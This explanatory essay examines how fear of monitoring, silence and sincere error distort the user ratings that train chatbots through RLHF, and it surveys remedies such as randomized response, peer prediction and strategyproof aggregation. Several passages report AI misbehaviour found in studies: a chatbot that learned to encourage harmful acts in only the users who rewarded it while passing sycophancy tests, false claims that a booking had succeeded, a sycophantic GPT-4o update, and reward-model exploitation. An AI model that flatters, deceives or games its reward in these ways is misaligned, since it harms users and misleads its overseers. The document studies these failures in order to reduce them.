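With the checker, the company knows about a larger number of serious incidents than it did before monitoring. The software detects enough false repairs to more than make up for the lost reports of them. But the company knows about fewer than half as many delayed claims as before, and the total doesn't show this drop.

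Automated detection can replace staff reports when incidents leave a trace that staff can't easily withhold. A system that only reads staff messages doesn't meet this condition, because a handler can avoid it by making a phone call. A detector trained on past fraud reports also fails if those reports left out the kinds of fraud that people were afraid to mention.

Even a good detector may not show why something went wrong. Software could have registered that two airliners descended too early on the way to Dulles, but only the first crew could have explained how they had misread the instruction. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, many US airline programmes that analyse flight data also encourage crews to write a report when an automatic alert may have gone off. NASA traces the beginnings of the collision-avoidance system to its scheme for collecting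 pilots' reports, and that system now detects some near misses that pilots might not have reported.

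## How distorted user feedback enters a chatbot's training

A chatbot's developer often has nothing to check users' ratings against, unlike the insurer, which can check a payment for a repair against photographs of the car.

Suppose the insurer also gives its handlers a chatbot that comments on their decisions. A handler asks whether she was right to approve a claim, and the chatbot shows her two answers. One tells her bluntly that she overlooked a sign of overcharging, and the other praises her thoroughness. She finds the blunt answer more useful, but she suspects that her manager can see staff ratings and that a thumbs-up on that answer would draw attention to her mistake. So she rates the flattering answer higher, or closes the window without rating either.

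### From ratings to the next chatbot

In RLHF, people first compare a model's answers. When several people judge the same answer, developers have to combine their judgements, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out. Developers then train a reward model on the results and use it to train the chatbot. Methods such as direct preference optimization train the chatbot on people's choices without a reward model, so false choices affect these methods too.

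Companies repeat this process for as long as they keep improving the product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta built 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, each cycle went roughly as follows:

1. Meta released a model and logged people's conversations with it.
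2. Engineers filtered out private and unsafe material and chose a varied sample.
3. Paid annotators compared pairs of answers and rewrote poor ones.
4. Engineers trained reward models on the comparisons. They also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up.
5. They used these models to select training examples and to train the next chatbot.
6. They tried out the new chatbot on randomly chosen users for a week. After its release, its conversations supplied data for the next cycle.

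Companies have a commercial reason to repeat the cycle quickly. Nie and colleagues trained one chatbot on prompts from conversations with the latest model and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first did 10.6% better on a measure of active users' engagement with the product. The newer prompts were therefore more useful for training, but the latest model had also influenced them more.

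### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. Engineers commonly fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards. The probability is 50% if they are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

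During training, engineers adjust the reward model to minimize the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Each person who chose A pulls the reward of A up relative to B, and each person who chose B pulls it down. If a share p of the ratings favours A, the two pulls balance when

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward gap therefore depends only on how often people said they preferred A, so a frightened employee's rating counts the same as a sincere one.

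### When misreports reverse the reward

Suppose 70% of users prefer the blunt answer to the flattering one. If everyone rates honestly, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in favour of the blunt answer.

If 30% of the people who prefer the blunt answer report the opposite, only 49% of the ratings favour bluntness (0.7 × 0.7), and the gap becomes −0.04. Missing ratings can have the same effect. If 60% of the people who prefer bluntness don't rate, while everyone who prefers flattery does, each 100 users produce 28 ratings for bluntness and 30 for flattery, and the gap becomes −0.07.

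| How people rate | Ratings that favour bluntness | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates honestly | 70% | +0.85 |
| 30% of those who prefer bluntness report the opposite | 49% | −0.04 |
| 60% of those who prefer bluntness don't rate | 48% | −0.07 |
| 30% of all users press the wrong button by accident | 58% | +0.32 |

The last row describes noise, meaning slips that happen equally often whichever answer a person prefers. Noise shrinks the gap, but it can't reverse a majority unless more than half of the ratings are wrong. People can also make sincere errors, such as preferring flattery because it feels good or trusting a false answer. A sincere error can reverse the gap as easily as a misreport can. But the person isn't hiding anything, so promising them that the manager won't see the rating wouldn't change it.

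Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of noise but makes the damage from misreports worse, because the developer becomes more certain of the wrong answer. If each rating has a 49% chance of favouring bluntness, flattery gets the most votes in 54% of samples of 100 ratings, 73% of samples of 1,000 and 98% of samples of 10,000.

A narrow majority takes fewer misreports to reverse than a large one. If 55% of users prefer bluntness, just over 9% of that majority would have to report the opposite preference to reverse the result. If 90% prefer it, more than 44% of the majority would have to. Reversing the result through silence always takes twice as many people, because silence only removes a vote from one side, while a misreport also adds one to the other.

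*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and says these users often hold extreme opinions. Suppose 3% of users normally rate answers, and that in every 1,000 users, 21 vote for bluntness and 9 for flattery. If monitoring discourages 14 of those 21 from rating, flattery wins by 9 votes to 7.

### What training does with the reversed reward

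A gap of −0.04 looks harmless, but the honest ratings would have produced a strong push towards bluntness, and that push is now missing. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new chatbot close to an earlier version, and Meta's training objective includes one. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best the chatbot can do is to multiply its original odds of giving one answer instead of the other by

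e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose the chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time, and β is 0.1. With the honest gap of 0.85, training would make it give the blunt answer more than 99.9% of the time. With a gap of −0.04, it would give the blunt answer about 40% of the time.

Another common technique, rejection sampling, is even more sensitive to small differences in reward. The chatbot generates several answers to the same question, and engineers keep the one with the highest reward as a training example. If the flattering answer always scores 0.04 more than the blunt one, engineers never keep the blunt one when the chatbot generates both.

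After the company releases the new chatbot, people rate it. If the same share of them still hide their preference for bluntness, their ratings will favour flattery again, much as the stable-signal theorem implies for any constant distortion.

Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Wu had to corrupt between one-sixth and one-third of the labels to halve the reward signal, and even then the usual measure of accuracy barely changed. In the example, if 24% of all users press the wrong button by accident, the gap halves to 0.42, but the blunt answer still gets the higher reward. A test that checks only which answer scores higher therefore detects no change. After enough misreports the blunt answer scores lower, but a test that uses ratings from the same users will count that as correct.

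### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

As of 2024, evidence of how far a chatbot might go to get good ratings came mostly from simulations. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users. In one setting, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

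The chatbot could also learn to do this selectively. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, it encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It identified the first group from cues in their descriptions, such as signs that they were easily convinced. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no worse than before training.

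Williams and colleagues give four reasons why real users might provide misleading feedback, none of which involves fear of being monitored. The first three lead to sincere errors. People like validation, they may rate an answer before its harm becomes apparent, and they can't see everything the chatbot does. For example, simulated users rewarded the chatbot for claiming that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. The fourth reason is that some users may deliberately try to steer a model towards harmful behaviour.

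A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the retraining had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

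OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and released the update. It finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

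In this real case, OpenAI trained a chatbot partly on user ratings and the chatbot got worse. The case doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings caused, because OpenAI had also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. There is also no sign that users misreported anything, and they may sincerely have liked agreeable answers when they rated them. The trial before release could easily miss the problem because it measured the model partly by the same kind of rating.

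### Why Meta limited its use of thumbs-up ratings

Meta's engineers reached a similar conclusion about their own product. Nie and colleagues found that a model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings was unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They give several reasons:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question but gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The model therefore favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
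- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "good night" are common, so the model learned to reward flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model could therefore predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the quality of the answer.
- The model relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

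All of these problems can arise even if every thumbs-up is honest. A user may give a thumbs-up to a pleasant goodbye because the whole conversation was useful, but training connects the rating with the goodbye. Meta used the model's predictions as an additional score for choosing training examples but did not train the chatbot to maximize them.

Careful comparisons by paid annotators didn't solve every problem either. Version 12 of the chatbot won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model Meta had trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. When users tried it, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The engineers concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

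The reward models also became outdated quickly. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61% of annotators' choices in that month's batch of live chats, but only 50% in October's batch, no better than guessing. A version that included the October data predicted 64% of the October choices. Nie and colleagues suggest that the conversations had changed or that live chats are harder to judge. A new chatbot could have changed the conversations, as in performative prediction, but so could new features or topics.

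### High ratings for conversations that may harm the user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude approve of conversations that may not be good for them. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads people to distorted beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

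The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgements, and these conversations often contained signs of regret.

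This pattern fits sincere error better than misreporting, because people who haven't realised that a belief is false have no reason to rate the conversation badly. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who already feel certain may also give higher ratings whatever the chatbot says.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model had learned the same bias. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used a standard Claude reward model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so a bias in users' thumbs-up ratings doesn't always carry over to the reward model. But the reward model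 didn't reliably discourage disempowering answers.

Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. They suggest that new models may contribute to feedback loops by changing who uses Claude, who rates it and how people behave with it. If so, a developer who compares ratings from before and after a release may be comparing ratings from different groups of people.

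### Complaints within the conversation

People also give feedback by writing "that's wrong" or by asking the same question in different words. In a dataset that Wang and colleagues used, an AI system detected dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. They trained a model to prefer new answers it had generated itself over the ones that had dissatisfied users. Training on about 4,000 examples raised the model's score on WildBench, a test based on real users' requests, from 48.7 to 51.1. Another method, which used the answers people had liked as good examples, lowered the score to 37.9, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

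Researchers disagree about how useful such remarks are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, then trained weaker models on the rewritten answers. In most comparisons, the weaker models did better on a set of short questions than models trained on answers the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaints. The models trained on the rewritten answers did worse on WildBench. Praise was also a problem, because some users praised a model for breaking its safety rules, apparently to encourage it to continue.

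Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user complaints are valuable. They asked models to revise unsatisfactory answers with or without the user's complaint. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

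But an AI judge often failed to recognise these improvements. When only the revision based on the complaint had solved the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues also used AI judges, so they may have underestimated what the complaints contributed. The two studies also tested different things, because a complaint can help to repair one answer without teaching a model much about future ones.

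Neither study shows that the complaints were true. For the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a revision as successful if it addressed the complaint, so a revision that followed a false complaint would also count. The AI system that judged this agreed only weakly with a human checker. In a second experiment, they inserted errors into good answers, and complaints again helped, but those complaints were written by a model that had been given the errors. The experiment shows that accurate feedback helps, but an employee who is afraid to criticise the company's chatbot may not give any.

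### Ratings without a preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings come from people who have no preference to misreport. It draws on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

In two datasets, some people rated the same or similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests meant much the same and differed in their technical wording. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more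 than 30 points.

People who rated inconsistently also tended to rate material as less harmful, by an average of 13 points, so their inconsistencies would not cancel out in a large sample as random noise mostly would. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Some of these verdicts would have changed by chance, because removing anyone from a small panel can change its majority, but chance doesn't explain the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

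Wu's study also included an experiment in which people chose between pieces of text and the experimenter then secretly swapped their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. So a company can't rely on people to catch wrong ratings by showing them their earlier choices and asking whether they still agree.

These findings make it harder to tell whether monitoring changes what a rater reports or what he prefers. The handler in the example prefers the blunt answer but hides that preference. A colleague with no firm view might ask himself which answer he likes, think of his manager, and honestly conclude that he likes the flattering one. Both ratings push the reward model towards flattery, although only the handler misreported his preference.

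### Paid labellers who secretly use AI

Developers also pay people to write examples for chatbots to learn from, and to rewrite bad answers, as Meta's annotators did. Some of these workers may let an AI do the writing. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, used AI to summarize research abstracts.

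In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then tested ways to discourage AI use among crowd workers on the website Prolific. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. In some versions they asked people not to use AI, and in others they disabled pasting or showed the text as an image to prevent copying. They estimated AI use with a classifier and afterwards asked everyone whether they had used ChatGPT.

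| Version of the task | Estimated AI use | Admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| No request, nothing blocked | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct request, text shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

The request by itself reduced estimated AI use only slightly, but far fewer people admitted using AI. We would expect this if the request mainly led people to hide their use. However, each version had only about 80 participants, and the share who admitted AI use was higher again when the researchers combined the request with a practical obstacle. Stronger evidence of concealment comes from 31 people who finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's website. They almost certainly used AI, but only 11 admitted it.

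Unlike most of the evidence on chatbot feedback, this study shows people giving false answers about their own conduct, probably to protect their pay or reputation. But it looked at written summaries, not ratings, so it doesn't measure how often labellers ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and report its preference as their own. The estimates also date from 2023, and AI tools and people's habits have changed a great deal since then.

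Hidden AI use doesn't always make individual examples worse. The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. But the AI-attributed summaries were much more alike, so a developer who trained on them would get less variety. When the researchers told people directly not to use AI, even the summaries that seemed to be human work kept fewer keywords. Disabling pasting also removed one of the clues that researchers use to detect AI. A company that watches its labellers more closely, as in the captioning experiment where people expected ChatGPT to grade them, may change their work in ways it didn't intend.

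### Evidence for the whole loop

None of the studies described here measures the whole loop, from monitoring to changed ratings to a worse retrained chatbot. OpenAI's update comes closest to the later steps, but the company didn't compare users who felt monitored with users who didn't. Veselovsky and colleagues measured concealment but didn't train a chatbot on the results. Williams and colleagues ran the full cycle of rating and retraining, but with simulated users who had no manager to fear. The reversal from +0.85 to −0.04 is therefore a calculation of what would happen if enough people misreported, and these studies don't show how many do.

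To test whether monitoring people's feedback affects the chatbot trained on it, researchers could ask people to rate the same pairs of answers and tell a random half of the raters that their manager would see their ratings. The researchers could then train a reward model on each group's ratings, use each model to train a chatbot, and ask new people to compare the two chatbots in private.

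## How to detect and reduce the distortion

Random assignment can also show a company how monitoring has changed its own data. The insurer could switch off the scoring for a randomly chosen tenth of its teams, tell those teams, and compare their messages with everyone else's. It should choose whole teams rather than individual handlers, because a handler who knows the system will read her colleague's reply may stay as guarded as before.

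Suppose that after six months the unmonitored teams mention 40 payment errors per 1,000 messages, and the monitored teams mention 10. Auditors then check random payments from both groups. They find 50 errors per 1,000 payments in the unmonitored teams and 45 in the monitored ones, so monitoring seems to have prevented a tenth of the errors. If handlers had stayed equally frank, mentions would have fallen to 36 rather than 10, so changes in reporting account for 26 of the 30 fewer mentions.

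This comparison can detect a distortion that stays the same under every version of the system, unlike the calculation that recovers the strength of feedback from successive models. But it detects only the distortion that monitoring adds, so it misses mistakes that handlers in both groups would keep out of writing anyway. It also underestimates the effect of monitoring if the unmonitored teams don't believe the announcement, or if guarded writing has become a habit. If the company has only 40 teams, just four are unmonitored, so one dishonest garage could produce much of the difference.

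The supplier can also train the next model on the unmonitored teams' messages, which keeps many guarded messages out of the training data. But nobody gets an alert if someone in those teams writes about a fraud.

### Survey questions that protect each answer

Surveys can estimate how many people are hiding something without identifying them. In one method, randomized response, chance decides who has to tell the truth. The insurer might ask 1,000 employees whether they have ever kept a suspicion of fraud out of writing. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads must say yes, whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If t is the share who have done it, the share who say yes is

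0.5 + 0.5 × t

If 58% say yes, t is (0.58 − 0.5)/0.5, or 16%. If only 6% admit to keeping a suspicion out of writing when the company asks directly, the direct answers understate t by ten percentage points. Assuming nobody confesses falsely, five in eight of the people who had done it denied it.

The coin protects people because only 16 of every 58 who say yes have really done it, but it also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, and the company would need roughly seven times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

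The method fails if people don't follow the coin toss. Someone who has done nothing wrong may not want to say yes, because only a "no" clears them completely. If one in ten of those who get heads says no, the share of yes answers falls to 53% and the estimate falls to 6%. This matches the result of the direct question, so the company would wrongly conclude that nobody had hidden anything.

A list experiment doesn't need a coin. Half of the employees, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than five years". The other half see the same four plus "I have kept a suspicion of fraud out of writing". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.06, the difference of 0.16 suggests that the fifth statement is true of 16% of employees. But the harmless statements add a lot of variation to the answers. If the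 number of harmless statements true of each person has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error with 500 people in each half is about 13 percentage points, too large to distinguish 16% from 6%. Anyone who answers "five" also reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

Both methods measure how much people change their reports, but they can't repair the training data. The insurer would learn that 16% of its staff had withheld something, but it wouldn't know what they had withheld.

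Randomization can also protect the ratings that train a chatbot. Before storing any ratings, the software could replace a random half of them with the results of coin tosses. If 70% of handlers prefer the blunt answer, 60% of the stored ratings would favour it (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), and the developer could calculate the original 70% from that. A manager who saw a thumbs-up on the blunt answer couldn't be sure that the thumbs-up came from the handler. The developer would need four to five times as many ratings for the same precision, and handlers would have to trust software that they can't inspect.

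### Checks on individual ratings

In *Position*, Ghafouri and colleagues propose several ways to check whether ratings reflect real preferences. A developer can repeat a question in a later session, reword it, change the order of the answers, or test whether different people understand "helpful" in the same way. These checks require extra ratings, and they mostly find people who have unstable opinions or interpret the question differently, so they would miss a handler who hides the same preference every time.

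The paper also lists predicting people's behavior as a sign that a preference is genuine, which could help detect misreports. Suppose handlers regularly give the flattering answers a thumbs-up, then correct their claims in the way the blunt answers recommended. Their conduct suggests that they found the blunt answers more useful. But this comparison requires the company to track what handlers do after reading each answer, and handlers who found out about the added monitoring might stop making corrections where the system can record them.

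### Paying for honest answers that nobody can check

A company can also try to encourage honesty through payment. It can't check whether a handler really thinks an alert was unfair, but it can base her payment on how her answer relates to other people's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains one way to do this, called peer prediction, which comes from a 2005 paper by Miller and co-authors. People earn more when their reports predict a randomly chosen peer's report well.

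Suppose two handlers judge the same alert. If one finds it unfair, there is a 70% chance that the other does too. If one finds it fair, there is a 20% chance that the other finds it unfair. The company treats a report of "unfair" as a forecast of 70% and a report of "fair" as a forecast of 20%, and pays

£10 × (1 − (p − x)²)

where p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the colleague reports "unfair" and 0 otherwise. If her colleague is honest, a handler who finds the alert unfair can expect £7.90 for saying so and £5.40 for calling it fair.

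Honesty therefore earns her an extra £2.50, which helps only if the money matters more to her than her fear of her manager's reaction. Handlers could also collude. If they all agree to call every alert fair, each earns £9.60, while an honest handler can expect only £7.90 or £8.40, depending on what she thinks of the alert. *Theorist Toolbox* warns that such uninformative agreements can pay at least as well as honesty, and that the scheme stops rewarding honesty if one person's opinion is statistically unrelated to the other's.

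*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a version of the method in which no other equilibrium rewards participants more than honesty does. This result requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how likely each opinion is, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic. The paper uses the method to evaluate and train language models, so it doesn't show how nervous employees would respond.

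The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of handlers call the alerts unfair, but the mean prediction was 15%. Each of them earns ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. If the mean prediction for "fair" was 85%, each person who gave that answer earns ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

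The first score is higher for answers that are more common than people predicted. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A handler who finds the alerts unfair will usually expect more colleagues to share that view than a satisfied handler would, so she has reason to think her real opinion will be more common than predicted.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) sets out several limits. Part of Prelec's argument assumes an extremely large group. Witkowski and Parkes found a three-person case in which honesty was not the best strategy and a person could expect to lose by taking part. Someone who predicts 0% or 100% can also incur an unlimited penalty, so designers have to exclude these predictions. Another weakness is that spread among the predictions lowers their geometric mean. Predictions of 5% and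 25% have an ordinary average of 15% but a geometric mean of 11%. A few handlers could therefore agree to predict very low figures for an answer so that it earned them more.

Both methods address people's reasons for changing their reports, and both require money and an organiser. They also conflict with anonymity, because whoever pays a handler has to know which answer was hers. An outside firm could make the payments, but the handlers would then have to trust it.

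### Strategyproof RLHF

A developer can change how it combines people's ratings instead of changing payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses both approaches as mechanism design, the study of rules that take people's incentives into account. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who disagree and want the finished model to suit them. Many existing methods estimate how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, then choose the behaviour with the highest total value, so labellers can gain by exaggerating their preferences. In a version of the paper's example, Ann cares only about frankness and Ben only about politeness.

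| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Frankness | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Politeness | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total value if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total value if Ann claims to dislike politeness | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben both rate honestly, the model gives answer A, which is worth 0.50 to each of them. If Ann instead rates answers as though she disliked each unit of politeness as much as she liked each unit of frankness, the model gives answer B, which is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to Ben, so the real total falls from 1.00 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single labeller who misreports can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly.

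The paper also proves that a perfectly strategyproof method can be very bad. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, such a method with k labellers therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. With ten labellers, it might choose an answer that only one of them likes over an answer that pleases the other nine.

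Their own algorithm accepts a small incentive to misreport in return for better results. It is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of preferences that best explains a labeller's choices. It works as follows:

1. It estimates from each labeller's choices how much weight they put on each feature.
2. It works out a range of plausible weights around each estimate, because the data are limited.
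3. It takes the median weight for each feature across the labellers, and does this for every plausible combination of weights.
4. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

Using the median limits how far one labeller can shift the result by exaggerating. Suppose five labellers give frankness weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.48 and the median is 0.4. If the last labeller gives a weight of 10 instead, the average rises to 2.3, but the median stays at 0.4.

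Some incentive remains, because errors in the estimates can change the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeller can gain no more than

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, d is the number of features and C is a constant. The number κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons give poor coverage of the ways the model might end up behaving. Four times as many comparisons from each person would halve this limit if κ stayed the same.

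The model also loses some alignment with average preferences. The authors' bound on this loss has two parts, which are roughly proportional to

√(d/k) and k × √(d/n)

The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second part comes from estimation error. If the number of labellers doubles, the second part doubles too, unless each labeller makes about four times as many comparisons. The bound also assumes that the median approaches the average as the group grows. If 60% of people didn't care about politeness and 40% cared a great deal, the median weight would stay at zero however many people took part, and the chatbot would ignore what the 40% wanted.

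The proofs also assume that each labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can vary these features independently. A real chatbot may not be able to become more frank without becoming less polite.

The largest gap for the insurer is that the theory covers only people who lie to influence the model. The handler lies about the flattering answer because she fears her manager, and using a median doesn't reduce that fear. If most of her colleagues do the same, the median shifts with their answers.

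### Newer work on strategic labellers

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary RLHF can come close to a strategyproof rule when labellers are decisive, meaning that each would choose the same answer nearly every time she saw the same pair. A perfectly decisive labeller can misreport which answer she prefers but not how strongly, so she cannot exaggerate as Ann did. The remaining deviation from strategyproofness shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive, so it matters most for close calls. But the frightened handler misreports which answer she prefers, and being decisive does not remove her incentive to do so.

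According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard reward models implicitly combine preferences in a way similar to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank. A voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she thinks the rival is second best. The paper suggests aggregation rules that are harder to manipulate, models that represent disagreement explicitly, and richer labels that record the context of a judgement. Like the median, these measures are applied when developers turn reports into a training signal, so they can limit the influence of false reports even when people still make them.

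### Keeping scores and training data apart

The handler has more to gain from rules about who can see her data and what they can use it for, and the insurer could adopt several.

| Measure | Effect on the loop | Drawback | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never score people on data collected for training | Gives people less reason to change their reports | The company can't act on what it learns about an individual | Staff don't believe the promise, or a manager gets access |
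| Never train on data used to score people | Keeps many distorted reports out of the next model | The supplier must collect other data | Staff are just as guarded in the other data |
| Confidentiality | Gives people less reason to change their reports | Investigators can't easily ask for details | The contents reveal who wrote them |
| Short retention | Limits later use against people and in training | Nobody can re-examine old decisions | A trained model keeps what it learned from deleted records |
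| Opt-outs from training | Keeps unwilling people's reports out of the next model | The data become less representative | Managers treat opting out as suspicious |
| Protection for people who report problems | Gives people less reason to stay silent | The company has to investigate more unfounded reports | Informal punishment is hard to prove |

The first two measures are easy to confuse. If the insurer only stops training on scored messages, handlers still have reason to ask for a phone call. The next model may improve, but the current one will still receive guarded messages. If the insurer only promises not to score the training data, handlers may speak freely in that data, but only if they believe the promise. At Meta, a similar assurance did not prevent a petition, and colleagues turned out to have access to private conversations.

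The insurer could therefore collect a separate training set from volunteers. An outside firm could remove their names, as NASA does for pilots who report safety problems, and give the insurer only the resulting data. This would cost the insurer more than using messages it already has, and volunteers may differ from everyone else.

Opt-outs have a similar problem. Say that 20% of handlers have serious concerns about how the company treats claims. If 60% of them opt out, but only 20% of the others do, then people with serious concerns make up 11% of those whose messages remain. Such concerns would appear in the training data about half as often as they should, even if everyone who stayed in wrote honestly. The company could estimate this bias by anonymously surveying both those who opted out and those who stayed in. It could also keep managers from seeing who opted out.

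An opt-out would have more force if workers owned their records. But judging by the model of withheld expertise, an individual right to refuse may achieve little if the company can train on a colleague's records.

### Tests of privacy controls in chatbots

Companies may worry that people who can remove private details will also remove everything useful. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested this with a chatbot that interviewed 188 Americans about their use of AI in job interviews, including use they had hidden. The study randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could not edit its answers, and another could edit them freely after the interview. The third could also edit freely, with help from an AI that highlighted identifying details and offered to replace each with a label, such as "[NAME1]", or a vaguer term, such as "school district" instead of the district's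 name.

| | No editing | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details per message in the final text | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifying details through editing | None | +2.6% | −41.2% |
| Answer quality, from 0 to 8 | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality, which an AI model rated for relevance, clarity and specificity. People who could edit freely often corrected typing errors or added information, some of it identifying. They still felt about as much in control of their privacy as the people with AI help did.

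The labels also make training data more useful by showing what was removed. "[NAME1]" shows that there was a name, but if a person deletes a sentence, nobody can tell that anything is missing. A few people in the free-editing group instead changed an answer, for instance from 2018 to 2023, which could introduce a false fact that looks like a true one.

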